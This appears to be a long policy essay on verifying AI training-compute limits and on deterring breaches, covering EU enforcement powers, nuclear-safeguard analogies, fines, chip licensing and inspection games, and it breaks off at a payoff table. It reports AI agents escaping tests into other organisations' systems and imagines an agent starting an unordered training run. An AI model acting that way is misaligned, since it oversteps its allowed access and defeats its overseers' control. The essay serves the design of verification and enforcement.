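### From an anomaly to a finding

The procedure for investigating an alarm should let an honest operator clear itself quickly without giving a dishonest one a way to stall. The table sets out one possible procedure for the example building.

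| Step | What happens | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | The power readings for one day exceed the limit for an alarm | The verifier shows that both sides had agreed on the limit beforehand |
| Request for explanation | The verifier asks what the chips did on that day | The operator accounts for the hours from its records |
| Further access | Inspectors read chip logs and question staff | The verifier shows what the explanation leaves open, and the operator shows that it has provided the access the rules require |
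| Independent re-test | A different team checks the same hours by another method | The team publishes its method to both sides and reports any result that favours the operator |
| Finding | The verifier decides whether the operator broke a rule | The verifier proves the breach |
| Appeal | A court or panel reviews the finding | The operator identifies the error, and the verifier defends its evidence |

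The operator has to explain the anomaly because it holds the records. But the request should name particular hours and chips, because an operator should be able to account for 10,000 chips on a given day but can't prove that it has never trained a secret model anywhere.

The burden of proof returns to the verifier at this stage, because a finding of breach may lead to a penalty. The standard of proof could depend on the consequences. A small fine might require only that a breach is more likely than not. The meter's alarm would not meet even that standard, because the chance of a breach given an alarm is only 47%. Cutting off a state's chip supply should require much stronger evidence.

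Investigating an alarm takes time, and the building needs only 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the verifier should be able to impose temporary measures before it has proved a breach. It could order the operator to keep all logs and checkpoints as soon as the alarm sounds, because someone could delete them in minutes. This would be a small burden on an honest operator. Suspending all work in the building would be a much larger burden and should require more evidence.

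Refusing access should count as a separate breach, provided that the rules allow the request and the verifier has offered a way to protect secrets. If it didn't, every guilty operator would refuse. But refusal doesn't prove that the operator trained a model, since an honest operator may be protecting customers' data or military work. A reasonable compromise is to penalise the refusal and also require the operator to prove that the disputed hours were lawful. Without that second requirement, a guilty operator would still do better to refuse if the penalty for refusing were much lower than the penalty for secret training.

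Companies may challenge such demands in court. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the example of the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, but the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before the court heard the dispute. It therefore remained unclear whether the government could compel a company to provide this kind of access. A verifier would be in a better position if a law explicitly required access to chip logs. Bernabei and colleagues would have chips record only essentials, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a run has passed a threshold, and not the training data.

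### What the European Commission may demand

The European Commission already has powers for most of these steps. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also fine a developer for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, so EU law treats refusal as a separate breach.

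The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months.

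Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, but only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see other companies' secrets. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance if it relied on misleading information. It has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, had asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models' security in its April comments on the draft.

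In 21 days, the example building could do about 7.2 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. The regulation partly addresses this problem. In urgent cases that risk serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, on evidence that appears sufficient at first sight. The regulation gives keeping a model off the market as an example, but doesn't say whether the Commission could also halt a training run. Its list of what the Commission could access also leaves out the cluster that trained the model, although the list isn't exhaustive. Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for certain AI systems, such as those a developer builds on its own model, not for the models themselves.

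### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it wouldn't have to rely on developers' statements.

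On 6 November, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learnt of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

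Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry an investigation in October, but in November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as something the Commission could do next. Of the six steps, the inquiry had reached the request for explanation.

The AI Act's scope is also in dispute, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might struggle to act on an undeclared training run until the developer released the model, even though the Commission's guidelines require the developer to notify it earlier.

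None of the reported questions is about how much compute was used for training. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain in an open letter that the EU AI Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including those about compute use.

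The AI Office may get closer to this through embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. It has planned a workshop on them for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists topics including how to settle disputes over an evaluation's scope and whether evaluators may publish what access the company refused. An evaluator already inside the company could probably resolve many alarms in a day or two.

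### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has decades of experience in dealing with suspicious evidence about states. Its inspectors work with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. An AI treaty could similarly define the smallest amount of unexplained computing that would require action. If the treaty banned training above 10^24 FLOP, that limit would be a natural choice, and the example building could reach it in about three days. Unlike the plutonium figure, which has stayed the same for decades, the computing threshold would need regular revision as algorithms improved.

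Inspectors would also learn less from an inventory of a data centre than from one of a nuclear facility. Krawec explains that operators of nuclear facilities must itemise their material, and that the IAEA compares these lists with its own measurements to find losses. Diverted plutonium would be missing from the declared stock. Krawec proposes confidential hardware reports based on this system, covering chips, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling, but a data centre that had trained a forbidden model would still have all 10,000 chips.

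The verifier would do better to balance chip-hours, as in Scher and Thiergart's scheme. Even if the verifier accounted for 95% of them, the rest could add up to a significant quantity in just under two months. Much of the missing time might have an innocent explanation, since chips sit idle or break down. Nuclear inspectors also have to accept small unexplained differences, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes.

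The IAEA also has timeliness goals for how soon its inspectors should detect a diversion. The goal is one month for unused plutonium, which a state could turn into a bomb quickly, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which would first need further enrichment. For AI, the goal should depend on the response window, the time from the start of a secret breach until a response would come too late. Krawec says the IAEA draws conclusions about each state roughly once a year. In a year, the example building could finish twelve training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

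Late discovery is also a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear material. Inspectors who find diverted plutonium can seal it or take it away, but once a training run has finished, nobody can be sure they have found every copy of the weights. The verifier should therefore aim to reach at least a provisional finding before a run could finish. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP in this building, that leaves less than three days, which is too short for most of the procedure. The parties would have to rely on automatic interim measures, a higher limit or smaller unmonitored stocks of chips.

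Special inspections carry over better to AI. The IAEA can ask to visit additional places, including undeclared ones, when a state's information is inadequate. In February 1993, it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. The refusal was enough for a finding, although the inspectors still didn't get into the sites. An AI treaty could likewise make it a breach to refuse inspectors access to an undeclared data centre that an informant had reported, and give the state only days to admit them.

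Inspectors would find the evidence there harder to interpret than in a nuclear case. Undeclared plutonium is a breach whatever its owner's plans, but a room full of AI chips could be serving a hospital or a film studio. A duty to register all chips partly solves this, because undeclared chips then break the rules regardless of their use. The evidence can also disappear sooner. Traces of enriched uranium can remain on surfaces for years, while an operator can wipe a chip's memory in seconds, so the verifier needs copies of the hashes from the start.

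Krawec rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware reports as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. A public database of news, company announcements and chip shipments looks much easier, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It could help a verifier judge whether an alarm is plausible, but someone would still need the authority to demand an explanation.

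### Miscounting, negligence and concealment

If the procedure ends with a finding that the operator trained a model with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and didn't notify the Commission, the right response depends on why the operator didn't notify it.

The operator may have miscounted. If it declared 9.9 × 10^24 operations, kept its records and documented its assumptions, the difference could come from leaving out the comparisons between tokens. The operator should correct the figure and take on the duties that apply above the threshold. According to Mondaq, fines under the AI Act require an intentional or negligent breach, so a careful developer with a wrong estimate should presumably not be fined.

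The operator was negligent if it should have known that it had crossed the threshold. For example, it may have kept no log of its fine-tuning or ignored warnings from its own staff. According to DN, Virkkunen remarked that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own AI agents are doing. An agent with access to the chips could conceivably start a training run that no employee had ordered. The company would not have intended the breach, but it would have chosen to give the agent that access without adequate monitoring.

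Concealment means that the operator knew about the breach and tried to hide it. The verifier should have to prove this, since it is the most serious accusation. Inspectors could look for false log entries, tampered sensors or messages between managers. They could also check for unexplained slowness or extra computing. In the experiments on disguised training, the disguises slowed the work considerably or required more computing, and an honest operator would rarely accept either without a reason. Smoothed power use is weaker evidence, because smoothing also protects the grid.

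A guilty operator has a reason to lose its logs deliberately and blame carelessness, so missing records should count as at least negligence. If the records are missing only for the hours that triggered the alarm, inspectors have good grounds to suspect concealment. An operator that reports its own error before anyone asks deserves more lenient treatment, but not if it does so only after learning that inspectors are coming.

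Under an agreement between states, inspectors also have to establish who was responsible for a breach, because a company may have hidden a training run from its own government as well as from the foreign verifier. If the government lets inspectors in and stops the run, it was at worst negligent in supervising the company. If it keeps inspectors out after learning of the evidence, the other parties can reasonably hold it responsible for the concealment too.

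## Setting penalties that deter companies

By the time a verifier has proved that the operator of the 10,000 H100s hid a training run, the run is probably over, so the penalty matters mostly because other companies will consider it when they decide whether to hide runs. The EU's fines may be large enough to make companies report their training, but they are probably far too small to stop a company from training an illegal model that would be very profitable.

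### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Suppose a breach would gain a company an amount G compared with its best lawful plan, the probability of a penalty is p, and the penalty is F. On average the company would gain G − pF, so if it cares only about the average result, the penalty deters it when

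p × F > G

If an undeclared model would gain a company $2 billion and the chance of a penalty is 30%, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion / 0.3, or about $6.7 billion, to deter the company. Suppose the law caps fines at 3% of annual turnover and the company's turnover is $30 billion. The largest possible fine is $0.9 billion, and the expected fine is $270 million, less than a seventh of the gain. Better detection wouldn't be enough, because even if the verifier caught every breach, the company would pay $0.9 billion and still be $1.1 billion ahead. With a 30% chance of a penalty, the cap would have to be about 22% of turnover to deter the company.

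The probability p covers everything that has to happen before the company pays. Suppose half of all hidden runs take place in buildings where the verifier has sensors, two checks together catch 78% of those, and three quarters of the findings survive an appeal. The chance of a penalty is then about 29%. Perfect checks would raise it only to 37.5%, because half the runs would still be in unmonitored buildings and a quarter of the findings would still fail on appeal.

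*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the economics of enforcement, points out that people respond to how likely they think they are to be caught, which may differ from the true probability. A verifier that secretly improved its sensors would catch more hidden training runs but wouldn't deter any more of them until companies found out. To inform them, it could publish how often it caught test runs without revealing how its classifier worked.

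In the standard theory that Polinsky and Shavell describe, the right fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. This formula is meant to let people break the rule if they gain more than the harm they cause. If a forbidden training run had an expected harm of $0.5 billion and a 30% chance of detection, the fine would be about $1.7 billion, and a company that stood to gain $2 billion would train the model and accept the risk. Allowing this may be sensible for minor pollution, where officials can estimate the damage, but it is harder to defend for a new AI model, whose harm nobody can estimate well. A legislature that wants companies to obey a training limit should base the penalty on the gain or the harm, whichever is larger.

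It would be a mistake for governments to save money by checking AI companies less and fining them more. In theory, larger fines can make up for fewer checks, because a 3% chance of a $67 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 30% chance of a $6.7 billion fine. But few companies could pay $67 billion, and most hidden runs would go undiscovered. Becker adds that people with judicial experience generally think the probability of punishment affects offenders more than its severity, although he found that none of the prominent theories of crime explained why.

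Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the benefit of complying. If a compliant company has a probability r of being penalised, the condition for deterrence becomes (p − r) × F > G. With r at 2%, the penalty in the example has to rise from $6.7 billion to $7.1 billion, and a compliant company would face an expected loss of about $143 million. Some compliant companies might give up useful work or pay for unnecessary precautions as a result.

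### Companies that cannot pay

A fine can't take more than a company has. If the company in the example had assets of $3 billion, a 30% chance of losing everything would cost it $0.9 billion on average, whether the official fine was $6.7 billion or $67 billion. So no fine could deter it from a breach worth $2 billion.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay in full the damages they owe "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the company can lose only $100 million, so it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer whose model could cause more damage than the developer is worth, which for the very worst outcomes is true of every company in the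 world.

A large company could also create the problem on purpose, by giving the training run to a subsidiary that rents its chips and owns almost nothing. Shavell discusses the remedy of extending liability to others who have assets and can control what the company does, such as a parent company. A legislature might also make major investors liable. But investors who couldn't have known about a hidden run can't prevent it, and they might respond to the risk by avoiding small developers.

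The form of liability also affects whether a developer takes precautions. Suppose safety measures costing $50 million would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The measures are worthwhile because they reduce expected harm by $100 million. If a developer with $4 billion in assets has to pay for every accident, however careful it was, the measures reduce its own expected loss by only $40 million, so it won't take them. If it has to pay only when it was careless, taking the measures removes its whole expected loss of $80 million, so it will take them.

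Shavell's model shows more generally that a rule based on fault still works at levels of wealth where strict liability fails. However, the court has to know which precautions were reasonable, which may be difficult when the technology is new. The developer also ignores the remaining 1% risk, so it may still train a model that isn't worth the danger.

Penalising the breach itself, rather than only a resulting accident, also helps when a company's assets are limited. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a fine for a dangerous act needs to reflect only the expected harm, which is smaller than the harm an accident would cause. If a forbidden run has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, and with a 30% chance of detection the fine would need to be about $3.3 billion. A few companies could pay that, whereas a penalty that applied only after the disaster would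 have to be at least $100 billion.

### Late fines and flat maximums

A company can start earning from a hidden model within weeks, but the fine may come years later. The European Commission has five years to impose one, not counting extensions. If a company discounts future money at 15% a year, a $6.7 billion fine due in five years deters it about as much as a $3.3 billion fine due today. Adding interest from the date of the breach would offset the delay for an ordinary business. Interest would do less to deter a company that expects the model to transform its position within those five years, or one that will probably go bankrupt if it doesn't take the risk.

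The people who decide to breach the rules may also bear little of the cost. A chief executive who owns 1% of the company bears about $9 million of a $900 million fine, and may have sold the shares before the company is fined. Most of the rest falls on shareholders who knew nothing about the training run.

Another weakness is that a company expecting to pay the maximum fine of $0.9 billion for passing a training limit by any amount has no financial reason to stop just above it. The fine would be no higher if the company continued the run and deleted the logs. Polinsky and Shavell call the solution marginal deterrence, which means that worse acts should carry higher penalties. A regulator could, for example, charge $100 million for every 10^24 operations above the limit. The fine for the example building would then reach the $0.9 billion cap about 26 days past the limit, and until then each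 further day would cost the company another $34 million if the regulator found out.

This keeps the penalty low for the first few days, which may encourage small breaches. A fixed charge for any deliberate breach, plus an amount that rises with the number of operations, would reduce that problem. The law should also keep a separate penalty for destroying evidence, so that a company near the maximum still has a reason not to destroy it.

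### What current laws punish

Article 101 of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 99 AI Act*, lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models. The figures for US AI laws come from two law firm briefings. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) covers California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) covers New York and Illinois. The table also includes the penalties that a 2018 law sets for breaking US export controls.

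| Law | Maximum penalty | Conduct it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaching the duties on general-purpose models, giving false or incomplete information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a demand for corrective measures |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send required documents, making prohibited statements, failing to report an incident, or not following the company's own safety framework |
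| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaching duties similar to California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaching similar duties, including a duty to have annual independent audits from 2028 |
| US export controls | Civil: twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. Criminal: $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison | Exporting controlled goods without a licence, or making false statements about exports |

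None of the four AI laws forbids a company from training a large model. A developer could use 10^27 operations, report them, take the required precautions and owe no penalty. The gain from breaking these laws is therefore what the company avoids by not reporting the model, such as the cost of tests, some delay and unwelcome attention, rather than the model's whole value.

Suppose those savings come to $20 million. At a 30% chance of detection, a fine of $67 million would be enough to deter the company, and the EU could impose more than ten times that on a company with a turnover of $30 billion. A state fine of $1 million would deter the company only if the breach saved it less than $300,000. Prosecutors might find several violations in one hidden run, since the company would probably have withheld more than one document and made more than one false statement. But they would need 67 violations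 to reach $67 million. If a law banned the training itself and the gain was $2 billion, they would need about 6,700.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, so the maximum fine is a thousandth of the property damage threshold. The Act does penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company writes that framework, and a vague one is harder to break.

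Illinois may be more likely to discover a breach than the other two states, because outside auditors will check companies every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, reports that the rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For these companies, even the $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue.

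The EU's percentage cap rises with the size of the company, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company's turnover had tripled from $10 billion to $30 billion, the maximum fine would still be $0.3 billion. A new developer with $10 billion from investors and no sales could be liable for only €15 million, less than it might spend on one hidden run. The limit could instead be a share of turnover, assets or the cost of the training run, whichever is highest. The EU allows fines of up to 7% of turnover for AI practices it prohibits outright. On turnover of $30 billion, that would be $2.1 billion, which exceeds the gain in the example but would deter the company only if it was almost certain to be caught.

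Export controls come closer to punishing the forbidden act, and the maximum civil fine rises with the value of the sale. If a smuggler makes a 30% profit on each sale and can be fined twice its value, a chance of detection just over 15% is enough to deter the smuggling. In July 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design tools, would plead guilty to illegal exports to a Chinese military university. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million for sales of about $45 million. Even if all the revenue had been profit, a penalty of that size would deter a company that expected a chance of detection above a third. But the sales had started ten years earlier, and a hidden training run would have finished long before the penalty.

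### Losing the market or the licence

A regulator can also stop a company from selling its model, as the European Commission now can in the EU. If the company in the example made a fifth of its sales there, a year's exclusion would cost it $6 billion in revenue. Its loss would be smaller, because some of its costs would also fall, but could still be several times the maximum fine. Exclusion also takes away future income, so it can penalise a company that is short of cash.

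Polinsky and Shavell treat the loss of a right to operate as incapacitation, which protects the public by removing the chance to do harm. A penalty meant to deter has to be larger if offenders are hard to catch, but the right length of an exclusion depends on how dangerous the company still is, regardless of how likely it was to be caught. A regulator might therefore readmit the company once outside auditors confirm that it has new managers and working controls.

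Excluding a company from the market doesn't stop it from using a hidden model for its own research, which may be the main reason for training it. Exclusion also punishes customers. If hospitals and government offices depended on the company's models, officials might be unwilling to carry out the threat, and the company would know this. A government could make the threat more believable by excluding only new models, so that existing services could continue.

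A licence for training would give a regulator similar power earlier, because a company that lost its licence could not lawfully start another large run, even if it had no products to withdraw. But a company wrongly found in breach could fall a year behind its competitors while it appealed. A court can order a government to repay a fine with interest, but it can't easily restore lost customers or a lost lead. Permanent exclusion should therefore come only after a full hearing, and any earlier suspension should be short and allow a quick appeal.

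### Cutting off the chips

Governments could also require cloud companies to stop serving a developer that has broken the rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as one of several roles for these companies. They could refuse customers who lack a required licence, or shut down a model that was spreading like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues compare this to requiring airlines to deny boarding in certain cases.

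Cutting off a company's access to compute would cause only a modest financial loss. At $2 per chip-hour, a month on 10,000 H100s costs $14.4 million, which is trivial next to a gain of $2 billion. But a provider can stop a run within minutes, while a fine lets it finish. A ban covering all providers would also delay the company's other projects, which might hurt more than the fine in a fast-moving industry.

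Many leading developers own their data centres or work closely with a single provider. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover computing that a company provides to itself, but regulators can hardly rely on a company to cut off its own access. An independent provider may also have a conflict of interest if it has invested in the developer or competes with it. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

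A provider that feared punishment for serving the wrong customer might cut off honest ones at the first suspicion. To prevent this, the law could require an order from the regulator before a provider cuts off a customer, except in an emergency, and make the regulator compensate customers for wrongful orders. The order should also be narrow. If the developer uses the same provider to answer its own customers' requests, the regulator could limit the number of connected chips the developer may rent, so that existing services continue but a large training run becomes difficult.

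### Chip licences that lapse

Under a chip licensing scheme, the regulator would send each registered chip a digital permit with an expiry date. The chip's firmware would check that the permit carried the regulator's signature and the chip's own identity number, and would stop or slow the chip when the permit expired. If the operator broke the rules, the regulator would refuse to renew its permits. The regulator would not have to find hidden chips, because they too would stop or slow down once their permits expired, unless the operator revealed them to get new ones.

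The length of the permit determines how much computation a dishonest operator can complete before the chips stop. At 40% utilisation, the example building could complete about 10^25 operations with a 30-day permit and about 2.4 × 10^24 with a seven-day permit. To keep the building below a treaty limit of 10^24 operations, permits would have to last less than three days. A short failure of the licensing system could then shut down thousands of honest data centres.

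The regulator could license a number of operations instead of a number of days. This would directly limit the size of a hidden training run, but a busy inference service would also use up its licence sooner, since chips do the same kind of arithmetic for training and inference. The operator would need frequent renewals and would have to show each time that its previous work was lawful.

A regulator ordinarily has to act to impose a penalty, but under a permit system it can penalise a company simply by not renewing its permit. A slow or hostile official could therefore close a company without making a finding. The law should require automatic renewal unless the regulator gives reasons, and provide a grace period while a court considers them. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could license any chip, and someone who attacked the regulator's servers could stop every chip, so several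 separate bodies should hold parts of the key.

Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist even firmware that only reports what chips do. Apple already uses an on-chip mechanism to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and they ask whether a government agency should be able to use such a mechanism and put the results in a national database. They also think AI companies may object less than privacy advocates expect, since as of 2024 the largest American ones had signalled that they were willing to work with the government on safety. However, a company might agree to share information and still oppose a device that could stop its chips. A more basic problem is that the security features of the H100s in the example were not built to withstand owners who want to remove the restriction.

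### Deleting the model

An order to delete the model directly targets what a company gained by breaking the rules. American regulators have used such orders for privacy breaches. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

If the company would lose the whole $2 billion gain whenever it was caught, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $6.7 billion to

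(0.7 × $2 billion) / 0.3 ≈ $4.7 billion

Deletion alone would not deter the company. It would still have a 70% chance of keeping the model, so its expected gain would be $1.4 billion. Adding the $0.9 billion fine would reduce that to about $1.1 billion. If the company had already sold access to the model, the order would also have to take away those profits.

Even after an order to delete a model's weights, an employee might secretly keep a copy. The company would also keep what its researchers had learnt and any smaller models it had trained on the forbidden model's answers. The order should cover those smaller models too. Inspectors could compare the hashes of the deleted weights with the chip logs to check whether the weights had reappeared.

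Deleting a lawful model by mistake could destroy months of work. A court could instead order the company to encrypt the weights, split the key between itself and an independent custodian, and delete all other copies. If the company won its appeal, it would get the model back, though perhaps after a competitor had overtaken it.

### Penalties for managers

Polinsky and Shavell argue that a company facing the right fine has good reason to control its employees. But the company can threaten them only with financial penalties, and an employee can't repay a $2 billion loss. They conclude that prison for employees may be useful even if the company can afford the fine. A prison sentence also can't be passed on to shareholders, and it may deter a manager who expects the company to collapse or become enormously rich before any fine is due.

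Prison is expensive for the public and catastrophic for someone wrongly convicted, so it suits deliberate concealment better than mistakes in counting compute. For negligence, a regulator could use milder measures, such as taking back bonuses or banning a manager from running an AI company for some years. The law would have to stop the company or its insurer from reimbursing the manager for financial penalties. Otherwise the shareholders would pay, as they do when the company is fined.

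Personal liability can also encourage managers to avoid learning about breaches. A chief executive might not ask what the chips were used for, or might appoint a junior compliance officer to sign the declarations and take the blame. To prevent this, the law could require a senior executive to certify the training records personally, after reasonable checks. The executive could then be punished for making no checks, but not for an error that careful checks would have missed. But some careful people might still refuse the job if the technical standards were unclear.

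### Damages and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay the people it has harmed. Illinois's law gives private parties no right to sue over breaches, so victims there would have to use ordinary liability law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect developers that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also meet the publication condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. The bill would encourage publication but remove much of the financial reason to do more than the protocol required.

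A developer bankrupted by a disaster could not pay full damages for it. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should add punitive damages in smaller cases, to charge the developer for the risk that the same conduct could have caused a larger disaster. Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage and a 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion. The larger risk has an expected cost of $100 million. Because the smaller case happens only 1% of the time, the court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to charge for that risk.

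The award in that calculation would give the developer a strong reason to reduce the larger risk before anything happened. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never occurred, and a small error would change the award by billions. The developer might also be unable to pay $10 billion. The award would be 1,000 times the ordinary damages, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Legislators could set a formula, though courts might still strike down the largest awards.

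Weil also proposed compulsory insurance, which makes a company pay for risks beyond its own assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, the person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000, so the person is more likely to avoid a dangerous activity that isn't worthwhile.

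The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions. If it can, a measure that reduces the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points cuts the premium by $500, whereas an uninsured person would save only $100 in expected payments. If it can't, the insured person pays the same premium with or without precautions and has less to lose from an accident, so the insurance can make people less careful. An AI insurer would therefore want access to audits and incident reports, and perhaps to the compute records that a regulator collects.

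Insurance would do little against a deliberately hidden training run. An insurer can't price a run it doesn't know about, and policies usually exclude deliberate breaches. Insurance also can't fully cover the largest risks, because insurers, like the companies they insure, have limited assets. Its best use is probably to price the risks of declared models and give insurers a financial reason to check them.

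A simpler alternative is to let only companies with enough assets train large models. This keeps out companies that have little to lose, but Shavell warns that it also excludes some that should be allowed in. A company might be able to pay for the expected harm from its activity, say $100,000, but not the several million dollars that an unlikely accident would cost. He finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm. In AI, a high requirement would also protect the largest developers from competition, and their assets might still be far too small to cover the worst accidents.

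If insurance were compulsory, a false finding of breach could force a company to close even after a small fine, because insurers might refuse to cover it. The regulator could require insurers to keep existing cover in force during an appeal, at a higher premium that they would refund if the company won.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A company that has broken the rule may keep hiding the breach because confessing would bring the full penalty. Polinsky and Shavell show that a regulator can offer a much lower fine for self-reporting with almost no loss of deterrence. The fine should be slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent. If the company faces a 30% chance of a $6.7 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $2 billion, so a fine of $1.9 billion would give it a reason to confess. A company that planned to breach and then confess would gain only $0.1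 billion, and a fine closer to $2 billion would remove most of that gain.

Under the $0.9 billion cap, companies would self-report only if the fine for doing so were below $270 million. A company that paid this fine would keep most of its $2 billion gain, so the regulator should offer the discount only if the company also gives up the model. But then companies might not confess, because losing the model would cost them more than the expected fine. A low maximum penalty therefore also limits what a regulator can obtain through leniency.

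Early confession is especially useful for AI. Polinsky and Shavell mention that early notice of an oil spill can help to contain it. Similarly, a company that reported a forbidden training run in its first week could stop before the model was finished, and inspectors could secure the weights before anyone copied them. The discount for confessing should be largest then and shrink as the run continues. It should end when the company learns of an alarm, because it then knows that a penalty has become more likely.

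The EU's general rules on AI fines require national authorities to consider whether the operator reported the breach itself and how much it gained. Article 101, which applies to developers of general-purpose models, includes neither factor. It requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the company has made. The Commission could probably still reward a confession, but a company can't calculate the benefit in advance. A published scale of discounts would help, as competition authorities have found with cartels, where the first member to confess can often escape the fine entirely. A hidden training run may involve only one company, but several employees will know about it, and any of them might report it before the company does.

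## Setting consequences that deter states

A fine deters a company because a court can collect it. If a rival state owns the data centre, no court can make that state pay. Other governments can seize its assets abroad, but it may decide that the breach is worth the loss. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine.

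When a state cheats, another state has to impose the penalty, and usually suffers some harm itself by doing so. As with companies, the chance of a penalty times its size has to exceed the gain from cheating. But the threat of a penalty deters a government only if its rival would still want to carry it out after the breach, because the government can work that out in advance. The penalty also has to arrive within the response window, before the secret programme achieves its aim.

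### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher analysed how an arms inspector should spread a few visits over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalises Dresher's game and reviews later versions. In the simplest case, which has one round, the verifier decides whether to inspect the building this month and the state decides whether to train a forbidden model there. An inspection always detects a breach if there is one. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists the verifier's first.

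| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | −1, 0 | −3, −6 |
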